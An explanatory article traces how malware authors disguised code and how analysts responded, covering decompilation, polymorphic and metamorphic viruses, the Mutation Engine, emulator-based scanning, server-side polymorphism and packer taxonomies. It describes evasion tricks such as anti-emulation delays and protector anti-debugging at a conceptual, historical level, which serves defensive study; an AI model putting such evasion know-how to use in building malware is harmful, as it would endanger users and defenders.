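# The contest between malware authors and analysts, and what it shows about reading hostile code

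## What is hostile code, and what counts as reading it?

Hostile code is a program whose author expects someone to analyse it and has tried to make the analysis fail. The main example is malware, software written to do harm, such as viruses that copy themselves into other programs, worms that spread over networks, and downloaders that fetch further malware onto a machine. Malware authors have disguised their programs since the late 1980s, and antivirus companies, incident responders and academic researchers have built tools to read them. Some makers of legitimate software protect their code in similar ways.

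Analysts almost never have the source code. They have a binary, the file that the machine runs, and reverse engineering means working out from that file what the program does. Whether this has become easier or harder depends on the analyst's task, how one measures the effort, and what the binary still contains.

### From source code to binary, and part of the way back

Programmers write source code in a language such as C, with names, comments and a layout meant for people. A compiler translates it into machine instructions and drops most of what the processor does not need. *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026), a review of 405 studies, reports that compilation removes the names of variables and functions, the comments, and much of the information about types, which records whether a value is a date, a price or a piece of text. Loops and conditions become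 jumps between addresses, and the fields of a record become distances in bytes from the record's start. Compilers also rearrange code to make it faster. For example, they may copy a short function into every place that calls it, so one function in the binary can contain code from several functions in the source.

Take an invented line from a shop's program:

```
if (customer->age >= 18) send_offer(customer);
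```

A disassembler turns the bytes of the binary back into instructions, one by one. Here it would list a comparison of 17 with the number stored eight bytes into some record, a jump past the next step unless that number is larger, and a call to the function at a certain address. A decompiler goes further and rebuilds something like C:

```
if (17 < *(int *)(param_1 + 8)) FUN_0013a1f0(param_1);
```

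The logic has survived, but the decompiler has replaced the names for the customer, the age and the offer with synthetic ones. *Behavioral Containment* (2026), a paper on matching source code to binaries, gives the two synthetic names used here as typical. When a decompiler can't determine a type, it prints a placeholder such as `undefined4`, meaning four bytes of unknown type, and it often leaves jumps as bare `goto` commands. The result is ugly, but *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (2026) counts it as a merit that the unresolved parts stay visible. A language model that rewrites the output into tidier code can introduce its own names.

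Many different source programs compile to the same binary, so no tool can promise to recover the original source code. *SoK* (2026), a study of source recovery by language models, bases its account of the problem on this point. The goal of decompilation is a program that behaves the same as the original and that a person can follow. The first decompilers, in the 1960s, were used to move programs from one kind of computer to another. According to Shimane and colleagues, the Hex-Rays decompiler made C-like output the standard for reverse engineers in 2007, and the open-source release of Ghidra in 2019 gave researchers broad access to a production-quality tool.

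Even the step from bytes to instructions can go wrong in programs that nobody has tried to disguise. Instructions for Intel-type processors vary in length, and nothing in the bytes marks off code from data. If a disassembler mistakes a byte of data for the start of an instruction, it may misread the bytes that follow as well. *XDA* (2020), a paper on disassembly by machine learning, gives an example where the standard tool objdump read a table of jump addresses as instructions and another tool, Ghidra, missed a whole function. No procedure can separate code from data perfectly in every program, so a hostile author can cause such errors on purpose.

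Unlike a decompiler, a debugger runs the program under the analyst's control. The analyst can stop at a chosen instruction, look at the memory, change a value and continue step by step. This lets the analyst see what the code does with the current input, rather than what it would do with any input.

### Static and dynamic analysis

Static analysis means examining a program without running it. It ranges from searching the file for readable text to spending days in a decompiler, and it can reach every branch of the code, including one that would run on only one day of the year. Its basic weakness is that it covers only what is in the file. Roundy and Miller (2013), in *Binary-Code Obfuscations in Prevalent Packer Tools*, list the reader's tasks in order: finding the bytes that are code, turning them into instructions, and grouping the instructions into functions. Packing, which stores a program's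 code in compressed or encrypted form and restores it only in memory, already blocks the first task.

Code can be hard to analyze even when it is present. In *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection*, Moser, Kruegel and Kirda replaced fixed values in programs, such as the address of the next jump, with calculations whose result a static tool could not determine. The altered programs still ran and evaded detectors designed to recognize malware despite superficial changes to its code. The researchers concluded that static analysis needs to be combined with dynamic analysis.

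Dynamic analysis means running the program, usually on an isolated machine called a sandbox, and recording what it does. Encryption matters much less here, since the program has to decrypt its code before the processor can execute it. For *An Inside Look into the Practice of Malware Analysis*, Yong Wong, Landen and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 professional analysts, one of whom hated working through a sample's encryption by hand: "It's much easier to run it and let it decrypt itself."

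The weakness of this approach is that the analyst learns only what happened in that run. The Michelangelo virus lay dormant for most of the year and delivered its payload on 6 March. Some variants of the Bagle worm shut down after a set date, and other programs wait for a particular file or for a command from their operator. Moser, Kruegel and Kirda warn in *Exploring Multiple Execution Paths for Malware Analysis* that if a program quits at an early check like this, the report of the run may contain nothing malicious.

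People long had to guess how much this matters in practice. *When Malware Changed Its Mind*, by Avllazagaj, Zhu and colleagues, measured it using 7.6 million records of program runs, which an antivirus company had collected from 5.4 million real Windows machines in 2018. The number of actions a malware sample performed varied six times as much from one machine to another as it did for harmless programs. A detection rule drawn from one run could therefore rest on details that would never appear on most victims' machines. A few more runs solved much of this problem, since file names gathered on three machines covered, on average, 90% of a sample's executions. These results apply only to common malware, because every sample in the data had run on at least ten machines, which would exclude a program built for a single victim.

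Most analysts combine static analysis with running the sample. Every common routine that Yong Wong and colleagues found included a run, with static analysis before it, after it or both. Fifteen of the 21 analysts kept their runs under five minutes because they had many samples and limited machines. Short runs are more likely to miss delayed behaviour.

### Four jobs

People speak of "analysing" malware when they mean quite different tasks, and a disguise that ruins one of them may leave another untouched.

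Detection means deciding whether a program is malicious, which may not require understanding it. A traditional virus scanner searches files for signatures, fixed patterns of bytes from known malware, and raises an alarm when it finds one. Securelist's *The evolution of self-defense technologies in malware* accordingly separates techniques that hinder detection from those that hinder analysis. A simple virus that looks different in every copy can evade a scanner even if a person could understand it quickly. Scrambling a program's code can make it very hard for a person to follow, but a scanner can still match it easily if every copy is identical.

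Naming assigns a sample to a family, a group of programs that share code or methods. Analysts do this largely to save work, because a variant of a familiar program can wait. But 14 of the 21 analysts interviewed by Yong Wong and colleagues said they still struggled to recognise variants. When Avllazagaj and colleagues grouped samples automatically by behaviour, a third of the samples fell into different groups depending on which run was used. They also cite a count that found 1.3 samples with only a generic label for every sample with a family name.

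Extraction pulls particular facts out of a sample, above all its configuration, which includes the addresses of the servers it contacts, encryption keys and passwords. It is a separate job because many new samples share most of their code with older ones and differ slightly in these settings, as the Japanese response team JPCERT/CC observed in APNIC's *Extract malware configurations with MalConfScan* (2019). A defender who knows the family wants little more than the new server address. However, extraction depends on naming the family correctly. The American military's extraction framework, Defense Cyber Crime Center's *DC3-MWCP*, usually needs a separate module for each family, so a misnamed sample goes to the wrong module.

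Information taken from a run can also be false. Botacin's *Fuzzing and Symbolic Execution for Multipath Malware Tracing* gives a worked example of a program that connects to a harmless address when it recognises a sandbox, but would call its real server on a victim's machine. An analyst who copied the address from the sandbox report into a blocklist would block an innocent party and miss the attacker.

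Full understanding means knowing what the program can do, under which conditions, and how. Cleaning an infected machine requires much of this knowledge, because deleting the malicious file doesn't undo the changes the program made elsewhere. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which AI agents must undo the effects of a synthetic piece of malware and leave the user's own data alone. Many professionals can do their work with much less understanding. Of the 20 analysts whom Yong Wong and colleagues could classify, one collected addresses and file fingerprints for blocklists, 12 looked for suspicious activity, and seven studied the methods and intentions behind whole attack campaigns. The interviewers chose people for variety, so these numbers are weak evidence of the proportions in the profession as a whole.

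### What "easier" could mean

The simplest measure for any of these jobs is the success rate, the share of attempts in which the reader gets the right result. Next come the time each sample takes, for analysts or machines, and the money it costs. Coverage is the share of all samples that any person or tool reads. It can be tiny even when the success rate is excellent, because most of the interviewed analysts who gave a steady figure examined between five and 20 samples a week, while hundreds of thousands appear worldwide each day. Durability is how long a method of reading works before malware authors find a way round it.

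These measures give different results for Guloader, a downloader in use since 2020 whose server address is encrypted. Lim and Wu (2023), in *Teasing the Secrets from Threat Actors*, followed it through several versions. At first the program decrypted all its text in memory at once, so anyone could find the address by searching a copy of that memory for "http". This took moments and required no knowledge of the encryption.

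In 2022 the program began adding those letters separately while it ran, so the decrypted address no longer started with them. Lim and Wu could still recover the address by brute force, since the key and the encrypted text were at fixed positions. Late that year the malware's authors broke the encrypted text into four-byte pieces and made the program compute each one with separate randomised arithmetic, and brute force failed. They also scattered instructions through the code that deliberately raise errors, followed by junk bytes that disrupt disassembly. Lim and Wu wrote an extension for the disassembler IDA to handle these, but by early 2023 a new kind of deliberate error had begun to defeat it. They then ran the program's own arithmetic in an emulator, software that imitates a processor, and intercepted the errors. This method again recovered the address automatically.

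Measured by success rate, Guloader's address was about as readable in 2023 as in 2020, and once the extractor was written, each further sample took little time. But it had become much harder to keep reading addresses, because each method stopped working sooner than the last. The text search had worked for about two years, brute force for less than one, and the IDA extension for a few months at most. Each replacement also took more skill to build. Analysts first had to recognise a sample as Guloader, and one sample with the newest defences got past every scanner on VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products. Even then, extracting an address did not mean understanding the program, because the emulator did the arithmetic without anyone having to follow it.

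### The stages in brief

The DOS virus Cascade encrypted part of its own code in the late 1980s. According to Securelist, the first polymorphic virus, Chameleon, appeared two years later, and ready-made polymorphic generators appeared two years after that. Metamorphic viruses, packers and protectors followed, and scanners gained built-in emulators. Rootkits, automated sandboxes and malware that checked for virtual machines appeared in the 2000s. Analysts used symbolic execution and automated deobfuscation against control-flow obfuscation, virtualization obfuscation and environmental keying, while defenders turned to behavioural detection and machine learning for the many samples that nobody would read. In the 2020s, analysts began using language models and then AI agents for reverse engineering, and by October 2026 *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) had described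 malware written to obstruct analysis by AI.

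## How did viruses escape signatures, and how did scanners respond?

The first PC viruses made exact copies of themselves, so an analyst only had to pick a sequence of instructions unlikely to appear in an innocent program and use it as the signature. In March 1990 the trade monthly Virus Bulletin (1990) printed a table of signatures, most of them 16 bytes long, and noted where in each virus the bytes began.

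The first difficulty for scanners was speed. Nachenberg (1997), in *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution*, recalls that early scanners searched every program from end to end, which was slow on a 4.77 MHz machine. Scanner makers then noticed that almost all viruses were shorter than 4 KB and sat at the start or end of the infected file, so searching less than 8 KB was enough. Later scanners began at the entry point, the first instruction the machine runs, followed any jumps from there, and searched only where the jumps led. Faster searching mattered more each year as the number of viruses grew. Virus Bulletin knew of 14 PC viruses in July 1989 and 46 six months later, and Nachenberg put the total at more than 10,000 by November 1996.

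### Encryption with a constant decryptor

*Cascade Virus*, a report of the period, dates the virus to late 1987. Each copy began with a short decryption routine, the decryptor, followed by the encrypted body of the virus. When someone ran an infected program, the decryptor restored the body in memory and passed control to it. The next copy used a different key, so its body looked different on disk.

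A toy version shows why this didn't achieve much. The operation XOR compares two bytes bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ, and applying the same key twice restores the original. A one-byte key has 256 possible values, one of which (zero) changes nothing, so a body has 255 encrypted forms. Here is a harmless four-byte body, the instructions that tell DOS to end a program, under three keys:

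```
key 00    B4 4C CD 21
key 01    B5 4D CC 20
key 5A    EE 16 97 7B
```

A scanner that looked for the encrypted body would need a signature for each of its 255 forms. But the virus cannot encrypt the decryptor, because the processor has to run it. The decryptor is therefore identical in every form except for the key byte, and one signature that ignores that byte catches every copy.

Real decryptors were usually distinctive enough for this. According to Nachenberg, most had at least 10 to 15 distinct bytes. Still, a short signature is more likely to turn up in a clean program or match the wrong virus. Some scanners therefore added a second check, called x-raying, in which they tried to undo the encryption themselves. In the toy example, this doesn't require the key, because XORing each byte with its neighbour cancels the key out. All three rows then give F8, 81, EC.

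In *The Evolution of Polymorphic Viruses*, Skulason works through a harder case in which the key grows by seven after every byte. Comparing the encrypted bytes with the known virus body reveals the pattern, with no need to examine the decryptor. This technique, X-raying, fell out of use because virus authors could easily defeat it, for example by applying three or more operations to each byte.

### Decryptors that change

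The virus 1260, which Securelist calls Chameleon, removed the constant part. Skulason analyzed it in the same March 1990 issue of Virus Bulletin. Its body was a modified version of Vienna, an older virus whose code had been printed in a book. Its decryptor did much the same work as Cascade's, with eight working instructions. But for each new copy, the virus inserted randomly chosen instructions that didn't affect the result, and it sometimes reordered instructions where the order didn't matter.

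Suppose the toy decryptor has five instructions, and each of the four gaps between them can hold one of eight do-nothing instructions or stay empty. That gives 9 × 9 × 9 × 9 = 6,561 decryptors, and with 255 keys, about 1.7 million copies. The bigger problem for the scanner is that the longest run of bytes shared by all copies has shrunk from the whole decryptor to a single instruction.

In the 1260 virus, that run was three bytes long, which Skulason judged too short to use as a signature. Three bytes can take about 16.8 million values, so any given three-byte pattern would appear about twice in 30 megabytes of random data, and real programs are far more repetitive.

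The virus was still detectable. Every infected file began with a jump to a point 1,260 bytes before its end, and the eight working instructions always appeared, in some order, within the first 39 bytes of the virus. A scanner could check for these features, but someone had to write a small program for this one virus, and some scanner makers kept up with such work much better than others. In June 1992 Virus Bulletin tested 17 products on 150 files infected with six viruses of this kind. Eight products found all 150, and two found none. IBM's scanner found only 20, although it had found every virus in the magazine's collection of those then in circulation.

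### The Mutation Engine

Skulason had warned that other viruses could use 1260's disguise. A Bulgarian programmer known as Dark Avenger wrote the Mutation Engine, which made a stronger disguise available to anyone, and uploaded it to bulletin boards, the dial-up file exchanges of the time. *1992 Michelangelo* dates the engine's appearance to January 1992, although a later introduction to Yetiser's *MtE (Mutation Engine) Review* (1992) gives 1991.

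The engine was a module of about two kilobytes, not a virus in itself. An author linked it into a virus, which then called it whenever it made a copy. The engine encrypted the copy and wrote a new decryptor for it. The package included instructions and a sample virus. The Christian Science Monitor's *Bulgarian 'Dark Avenger' Part of East-Bloc Legacy* reports that it also listed a telephone number for technical support.

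The engine's decryptors varied more than those of the 1260 virus. It could do the same arithmetic with different instructions, keep its working values in different registers (small storage locations in the processor), and change the decryptor's length. Scanner makers responded by studying the engine. In one method that Skulason describes, the scanner initially treats every file as infected. It follows the supposed decryptor instruction by instruction, and clears the file as soon as it finds one that the engine could not have produced. If it reaches the end without finding one, it reports an infection.

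Yetiser tested three scanners, one of them his own, on 1,000 infected files for each of two viruses that used the Mutation Engine. All three detected every file infected with the first virus, but for more than 930 of the files they identified only the engine, not the virus using it. With the second virus, F-PROT misnamed 61 files and missed three, and its faster scanning mode missed all 1,000. Detection had largely recovered within months, but naming remained poor. Disinfection was harder still, because a virus usually stored the bytes it had displaced from the host program in its encrypted part.

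Missing even three infected files in a thousand can do harm. *A Discussion of Polymorphism* cites early tests by the researcher Vesselin Bontchev in which three scanners missed between 0.04% and 7.86% of the copies of another Mutation Engine virus. Bontchev regarded anything short of 100% detection as almost a complete failure. Ször and Ferrie (2001) explain why in *Hunting for Metamorphic*. If the user restores the infected files that the scanner found, the missed copies infect them again, and some of the new copies also escape detection. If the scanner misses a tenth of the new copies each time and the virus reinfects every restored file between scans, then after ten rounds 65% of the files carry an infection that the scanner cannot detect.

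Only 33 viruses used the engine, according to the introduction to Yetiser's report, although many people had expected a flood of them. Sharing an engine had a drawback for virus authors, because a detector for the engine's output caught every virus that used it, including those written after the detector.

### Generic decryption

Other engines followed, and writing a detector for each took skill. The detectors also raised more false alarms as the engines improved, because some harmless program was bound to resemble one of the many possible decryptors. But every copy of a polymorphic virus still had to decrypt itself to run, and the decrypted body in memory was always the same.

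Generic decryption, which several companies built into their scanners in the mid-1990s, makes use of this. Nachenberg describes three parts: an emulator, an ordinary signature scanner, and a control module that decides when to stop. They work together as follows:

1. The scanner loads the suspect program into the emulator, where it cannot touch the real machine.
2. The emulator carries out the program's instructions from the entry point. If the file is infected, these soon include the decryptor.
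3. At intervals, the signature scanner searches the parts of the emulated memory that the program has changed.
4. If a signature matches, the scanner reports the virus by name. If none does, the control module either lets the program continue or gives up.

The virus decrypts itself in the emulator, so the number of possible decryptors and the complexity of the encryption no longer matter. One signature from the constant body detects every copy. Even a new engine needs no new detector if the emulator can run its decryptors. The scanner can also use the decrypted body to tell related viruses apart and recover the bytes it needs to repair the host program.

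Some products tried a less demanding version that stepped through the decryptor on the real processor. Skulason considered this dangerous because scanning a file would set the virus spreading if it escaped the scanner's control.

According to Nachenberg, a virus author might spend weeks or months on an elaborate engine, while a researcher with generic decryption could add detection in minutes or hours. Nachenberg worked for Symantec, which sold antivirus software, and the article gives no measured detection rates or scanning times. But Skulason agreed that antivirus producers were keeping up, and said the drawback users noticed most was slower scanners.

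Emulation took a lot of time because most files are clean. In an infected file the emulator can stop at the first match, but a clean file never produces one, so the control module needs a rule for when to stop. Nachenberg estimated that emulating each program for five minutes would catch almost all polymorphic viruses, but checking 1,000 clean programs would then take 83 hours. Stopping after 15 instructions would be fast, but some decryptors began with more do-nothing instructions than that. No rule works for every program. Nachenberg compared the difficulty to the halting problem, Turing's proof that no program can always tell whether another will ever finish, and Fred Cohen had already proved a similar limit for virus detection.

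Virus authors soon exploited the time limit. An antivirus researcher whose recollections Thoughtworks published describes authors working out how many instructions a given emulator would run, perhaps 5,000 or 50,000, and putting that many useless ones before the decryptor. Others added loops that only wasted time, hoping users would lose patience and switch the scanner off. Some decryptors checked whether they were running in an emulator. Others used instructions that worked on only one model of processor, which an emulator of a different model would get wrong. Nachenberg thought that emulating every processor type, about 20 runs per file, would make a scanner unusable, so a few viruses still needed detectors written by hand.

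### Viruses with no constant body

Metamorphic viruses lack the constant body that generic decryption relies on. The researcher Igor Muttik called them "body-polymorphics". They rewrite the whole program for each copy, and many don't use encryption. When Skulason surveyed polymorphism in the 1990s, viruses that replaced their own instructions with equivalent ones were only a theoretical possibility.

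Ször and Ferrie trace how metamorphic viruses arrived on Windows. An early and weak form, the Ghost virus of 2000, could arrange its ten subroutines in 3,628,800 orders. Scanners could still find it with a signature, because the code inside each subroutine stayed the same. Zperm, from the same year, swapped individual instructions for equivalents and inserted jumps throughout its code. It never rebuilt a fixed body, so scanners could not match a signature in the file or in memory.

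Zmist went further in 2001. *Zmist Opportunities* (Ferrie and Ször, 2001) describes how the virus took a host program apart, moved blocks of code aside, placed its own code among them and corrected all the addresses that had shifted. This took 32 megabytes of memory, a lot for the time. The virus also left the host's entry point alone, so a scanner had no obvious place to start. Because the virus inserted itself at a random spot in the host, its code sometimes never ran.

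Simile followed in March 2002. *Striking Similarities* (Perriot, Ferrie and Ször, 2002) describes how the virus made a new copy of itself. Simile translated its machine code into an intermediate form and removed the useless instructions that earlier generations had added. It then rearranged the remaining code, added new useless instructions, and translated the result back into machine code. Without the removal step, the virus would have grown longer with every generation.

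Scanner makers looked for other features that stayed constant, some of them in the file's layout. In its encrypted form, Zmist made the host's data section at least 32 KB larger in memory than on disk. Scanners could check this quickly, but harmless compressed programs can look the same. Some metamorphic viruses always ran their essential instructions in the same order, so a scanner could disassemble the code, skip the filler and check the sequence.

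Scanners needed an emulator to detect the DOS virus ACG. Its arithmetic differed from copy to copy, but whenever a virus of one ACG class made a particular request to the operating system, two registers held the same values, because a virus that varies its calculations must still make the right request. The scanner could let the program run up to that request and check those values.

These methods worked, but they lacked the main advantage of generic decryption, which was that each new virus took little effort to detect. Analysts now had to study every metamorphic virus closely and write a separate routine for it. Ször and Ferrie reported that detecting a single such virus, even one that had never spread in public, could slow scanning by 5–15%. Most products still sometimes missed ACG, although it appeared regularly in Virus Bulletin's tests.

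Ferrie and Ször ended their account of Zmist by saying that analysts were "one step ahead" of virus writers, but researchers wrote in Virus Bulletin (2004) that viruses had so far had the upper hand. Both can be right, because an expert could defeat any one of these viruses, but nobody had an efficient method that worked on all of them.

### Why so few authors followed

Ször and Ferrie expected metamorphic viruses to be one of the decade's great challenges, but by 2007 Securelist described polymorphism and related techniques as uncommon. Nobody seems to have asked the virus writers why, but analysts' reports suggest some reasons.

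One limit on viruses that rewrote their own code was the work needed to create them. Simile had about 14,000 lines of assembly code, and about 90% of them belonged to the engine that rewrote it. The code was so complicated that the virus sometimes produced garbage or destroyed files by accident, which could hinder its spread and expose it. Someone who adapted it for a third variant understood it so badly that the new message rarely appeared correctly. Simile did reach some large companies in Spain, so the technique could work outside a laboratory, but Perriot and colleagues described this as a minor outbreak. Meanwhile, according to Ször and Ferrie, people who could do little more than cut and paste were assembling e-mail worms from published code.

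According to Securelist, polymorphic code is worth the trouble only when a program copies itself, because each copy then gets a new appearance without further work by the author. Most newer malware consisted of Trojans, which don't copy themselves. Their authors could use a packer instead. Changing even one byte of the original program before packing it produces a completely different sequence of bytes. This gave authors much of the benefit of a mutation engine without having to write one.

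### Server-side polymorphism

A program that doesn't copy itself can still look different to every victim if the attacker changes it before delivery. In server-side polymorphism, an engine on the attacker's server produces a new version of the malware for each download or at regular intervals, and the victim receives only the finished file.

This removes several problems that virus authors had faced. The engine can be as large and slow as the attacker likes, since it never runs on a victim's machine. A faulty copy loses the attacker only one infection, because it doesn't make further copies that would carry the fault. The attacker can also test each new version on current scanners before sending it out, and replace the engine without touching any machine already infected.

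The server can even start from source code. In *Hunting for Metamorphic*, Ször and Ferrie describe a Windows virus called Apparition that carried its own source code, added and removed junk code, and recompiled itself whenever it found a compiler on the victim's machine. They note that changing source code is much simpler than changing machine code. Apparition was limited because few Windows users had a compiler, but an attacker can install one on the server.

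When the engine stays on a server, analysts lose access to its code as well as a fixed signature. Yetiser had the Mutation Engine when he worked out how to detect it, so he could read its code and generate as many samples as he needed. A virus has to carry its engine to reproduce, so anyone who catches the virus has the engine too. With a server-side engine, analysts have only the files they collect, and must infer from them what else the engine might produce. An emulator can still expose a constant program wrapped in changing encryption, but if the server rewrites the program itself, there may be no constant body to find.

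Skulason gives an example of how a collection of samples can mislead. One antivirus company obtained the virus samples that a magazine was going to use in a comparative review, and apparently added signatures for those files alone. Its scanner scored 100% in the review, but later examination showed that it detected only 5% of the copies the virus could produce.

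## How do packers hide a program, and how well can it be unpacked?

A malware author who uses a packer instead of a mutation engine compiles the program as usual, then runs the packer on the finished file. The packer compresses or encrypts the code and data and adds a short routine, the stub, that restores them when the program runs. Programmers first used packers to make files smaller. UPX, which Roundy and Miller name as the most popular packer among malware authors, hides a program only by compressing it.

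### From double click to original code

Suppose someone double-clicks a file packed with UPX. Windows loads the file and starts at its entry point, which now belongs to the stub. The stub does three things:

1. It decompresses the code and data, and writes them to the memory addresses they occupied in the original program. Many instructions refer to fixed addresses and would fail anywhere else.
2. It repairs the program's links to system functions. A Windows program opens files and network connections by calling functions in shared libraries, and it finds them through the import address table, a list that Windows normally fills in when it loads the program. The names of these functions reveal a lot about what the program does. UPX compresses the original list as well, and leaves a small one in its place with two functions, one that loads a library and one that looks up a function's address.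 The stub uses these two to rebuild the original list.
3. It jumps to the original entry point, where the program began before packing. This is called the tail jump. From then on the program runs as if nobody had packed it.

An analyst can reverse packing by hand, usually by running the program in a debugger up to the tail jump, copying the memory into a new file, setting the entry point back to the original one, and rebuilding the list of imports. The new file works without the stub.

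At first, security companies faced only a few dozen packers and wrote a separate unpacker for each. This was practical because each packer usually put the same tail jump in every file. Then some packers began generating a different tail jump for each file. By 2008, according to Roundy and Miller, a third of packed malware used custom or private packers, for which nobody had an unpacker ready.

### Watching for written code that runs

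Analysts needed a method that didn't depend on the packer. Like a polymorphic virus, a packed program has to write its real instructions into memory before they can run. Here is an invented stub that restores a four-byte program, the same one that served as the toy virus body earlier:

```
step   instruction at   effect
1      9000             writes B4 to address 1000
2      9005             writes 4C to address 1001
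3      900A             writes CD to address 1002
4      900F             writes 21 to address 1003
5      9014             jumps to address 1000
6      1000             runs the bytes written in steps 1 and 2
```

A monitor that records every address the program writes to will raise a flag at step 6, when the processor runs an instruction at one of those addresses. At that moment the whole program is in memory, ready to copy, and address 1000 is its original entry point. As with generic decryption, this works regardless of how the stub computed the bytes. The general rule is to watch for memory that the program writes and then executes. Matching this rule doesn't show that a program is malicious, because the Java virtual machine also writes instructions into memory and runs them.

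*SoK: Deep Packer Inspection* (Ugarte-Pedrero, Balzarotti and colleagues, 2015) describes several tools built on this idea. PolyUnpack (2006) looked for instructions that ran but that it could not disassemble from the file, since these must have appeared during the run. Renovo (2007) ran the program in an emulator, followed it instruction by instruction, and saved a copy of memory each time new code appeared. OmniUnpack (2007) used the operating system's memory protection to watch whole pages of memory, and called a virus scanner whenever a page of new code was about to run.

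Following every instruction slows a program by orders of magnitude. Watching memory pages is fast enough for antivirus software, but less exact. If a packer keeps code and changing data on the same page, each ordinary write to the data makes the code look newly unpacked. Roundy and Miller report thousands of these false unpacking events for OmniUnpack and a similar tool, Justin.

When the rule raises several flags, the unpacker must pick the one that marks the tail jump. The tool Pandora's Bochs chose the last jump into written memory. Justin checked whether the stack pointer, which marks the top of the program's working storage, had returned to its starting value, as it does when a stub restores the stack. This check fails on the packer Yoda's Protector, which doesn't return the pointer to that value.

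The write-then-execute rule solved the problem for simple packers like UPX, because a single stub unpacks the whole program before making one jump to it.

### What common packers add

A 2008 survey by the antivirus company Panda identified the 15 packers that malware authors used most, and Roundy and Miller examined 12 of them. The packers' stubs ranged from 158 bytes in FSG to 28,856 bytes in ASProtect, which is a protector.

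Most of the 12 packers restored their code in several stages, so much of the stub was unreadable in the file. ASProtect begins with seven decryption loops in a row, each of which decrypts the next. No jump separates the loops, so a disassembler reading the file runs straight from valid instructions into encrypted bytes. It may not detect the change, because almost any bytes look like valid instructions on an Intel-type processor.

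Other tricks exploit assumptions built into analysis tools. A `call` instruction normally runs a function and then returns to the next instruction. About 7% of the calls in the stubs never returned there, so a disassembler that continued decoding at that point could treat junk bytes as code. UPack put code and data into little-used fields of the file's header, which made two standard tools, IDA Pro and OllyDbg, misread the file. Yoda's Protector erased its stub after use, overwriting up to 8,844 bytes at once.

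One well-known trick in academic work on obfuscation is a branch that always goes the same way but whose condition is hard for a tool to evaluate, with junk code on the side that never runs. Roundy and Miller found no certain example in any of the stubs, though they note that such branches are hard to distinguish from rarely used error handling. Their survey probably understates how strong packers had become, because the three packers they could not yet analyse included the protectors Themida and Armadillo.

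Protectors also interfere with the program after the tail jump. Armadillo fills the import address table with the addresses of its own routines, which check for tampering before passing calls to Windows. ASProtect copies the first instructions of a system function and makes the program run the copy, so an analyst monitoring the start of the real function misses the call. The copies are in memory outside the program's own area, so an unpacked file that lacks them crashes. Roundy and Miller knew of no general way to remove these changes automatically. Most unpackers of the time did only part of the unpacking, worked only on some packers, or produced a file that an analyst could read but not run.

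A malware author who uses a packer gets these defences without writing them. Virus Bulletin, in *Custom packer defeats multiple automation systems* (2015), notes that the tricks used against automated analysis are often in the packer rather than the malware itself.

### Layers, processes and pieces

Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues argued that researchers had moved on from unpacking too early. Nobody had checked how often the assumptions behind existing tools were true. These tools assumed that the whole program is in memory at some moment, that it appears in the last layer, that the packer finishes before the program starts, and that everything happens in one process.

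In this analysis, code from the file itself is layer 0, code that layer 0 writes is layer 1, and so on. If several layers write to the same place, the code there belongs to the layer one above the highest of them. For example, if layer 4 restores some code and layer 2 then corrects a few bytes of it, the code belongs to layer 5.

They ran two collections of files in an instrumented emulator. One had 685 files made with 389 off-the-shelf packers. The other started from 7,729 malware samples submitted to the Anubis sandbox between 2007 and 2014. These looked packed, but three identification tools failed to recognise a packer. Of these samples, 6,088 did unpack code while running. The researchers sorted both collections into six classes by how hard it is to recover the original program:

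| Class | How the program returns to memory | Off-the-shelf packers | Custom packers |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | One stub restores everything, then jumps to it | 25.3% | 7.3% |
| II | Several layers run in order, each restoring the next | 8.2% | 12.4% |
| III | The layers jump back and forth before the tail jump | 51.4% | 65.6% |
| IV | The whole program is restored, but other packer code keeps running alongside it | 12.6% | 13.8% |
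| V | The packer restores the program piece by piece, as it is needed | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| VI | The packer also hides each piece again after use | 1.8% | 0.2% |

In Types I to IV, which cover 99% of the custom-packed samples, the complete program is in memory at some point. Copying the memory was therefore a sound basic approach for almost all of those samples. The difficulty was knowing when to copy it and which part was the program. A file protected with ACProtect had 216 layers, and the original code was in the second. In 14% of the custom-packed samples and about 10% of the off-the-shelf ones, the last layer held only packer code, so a tool that saved the last layer would have missed the program.

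Armadillo's strongest setting shows how Type VI works. It puts the program in a child process, marks the program's memory pages as not executable, and attaches a parent process to the child as a debugger. Whenever the child reaches one of these pages, the processor raises an error. The parent catches the error, writes the page's real contents, and lets the child continue. Only one piece of the program is readable at any moment, and an analyst can't easily attach another debugger because the parent is already attached.

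With Type V, an analyst can copy the memory at the end of the run and get every piece that ran. With Type VI, the analyst has to make many copies and join them. In both cases, code on a branch that never ran stays encrypted. An analyst can try to reach it by forcing the program down many branches. In his doctoral thesis, *New perspectives in classification, complexity analysis and unpacking of run-time packers* (2015), Ugarte-Pedrero notes that this works badly on heavily obfuscated code and doesn't scale to large programs. He proposed optimisations that made it more feasible to use on packers.

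The mix of custom packers barely changed over the period. Type III stayed between 61% and 71% of samples every year, and complexity showed no upward trend. Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues offer two explanations. Restoring a program in pieces is hard to implement and slows the program down, and a Type III packer may already be enough to defeat automated scanners. If the second is right, the lack of escalation is a bad sign for defenders, because malware authors had stronger tools available and didn't need them.

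The shares reported for each class are less exact than they look. The researchers assigned a sample to Type III when the emulator couldn't separate the packer's code from the program's, so some Type III samples may belong to Type IV. They also left out virtualization obfuscation, which never restores the original instructions.

### When another program does the writing

Much malware injects code into other processes, such as the Windows file manager, and continues running there. It can often get Windows or the target program to write that code into memory. A tool that tracks only writes made by the malware's own instructions then misses the new code.

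Korczynski's *Precise system-wide concatic malware unpacking* (2019) presents a tool called Minerva, which marks the malware's bytes and tracks them, and anything derived from them, throughout the system. If marked bytes run, Minerva treats them as part of the malware, whichever process wrote them.

Korczynski compared Minerva with the unpacker of Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues on nine small programs of known behaviour. Four stayed in one process, and both tools counted their layers correctly. The other five injected code into another process, which Minerva followed every time and the older tool never did. The test favoured Minerva because Korczynski wrote the programs to exercise the weaknesses he had identified. On 11 real samples from four malware families, Minerva found more processes than the older tool in eight cases and fewer in three. But the two tools ran on different versions of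 Windows, and each reported some processes that the malware had not entered.

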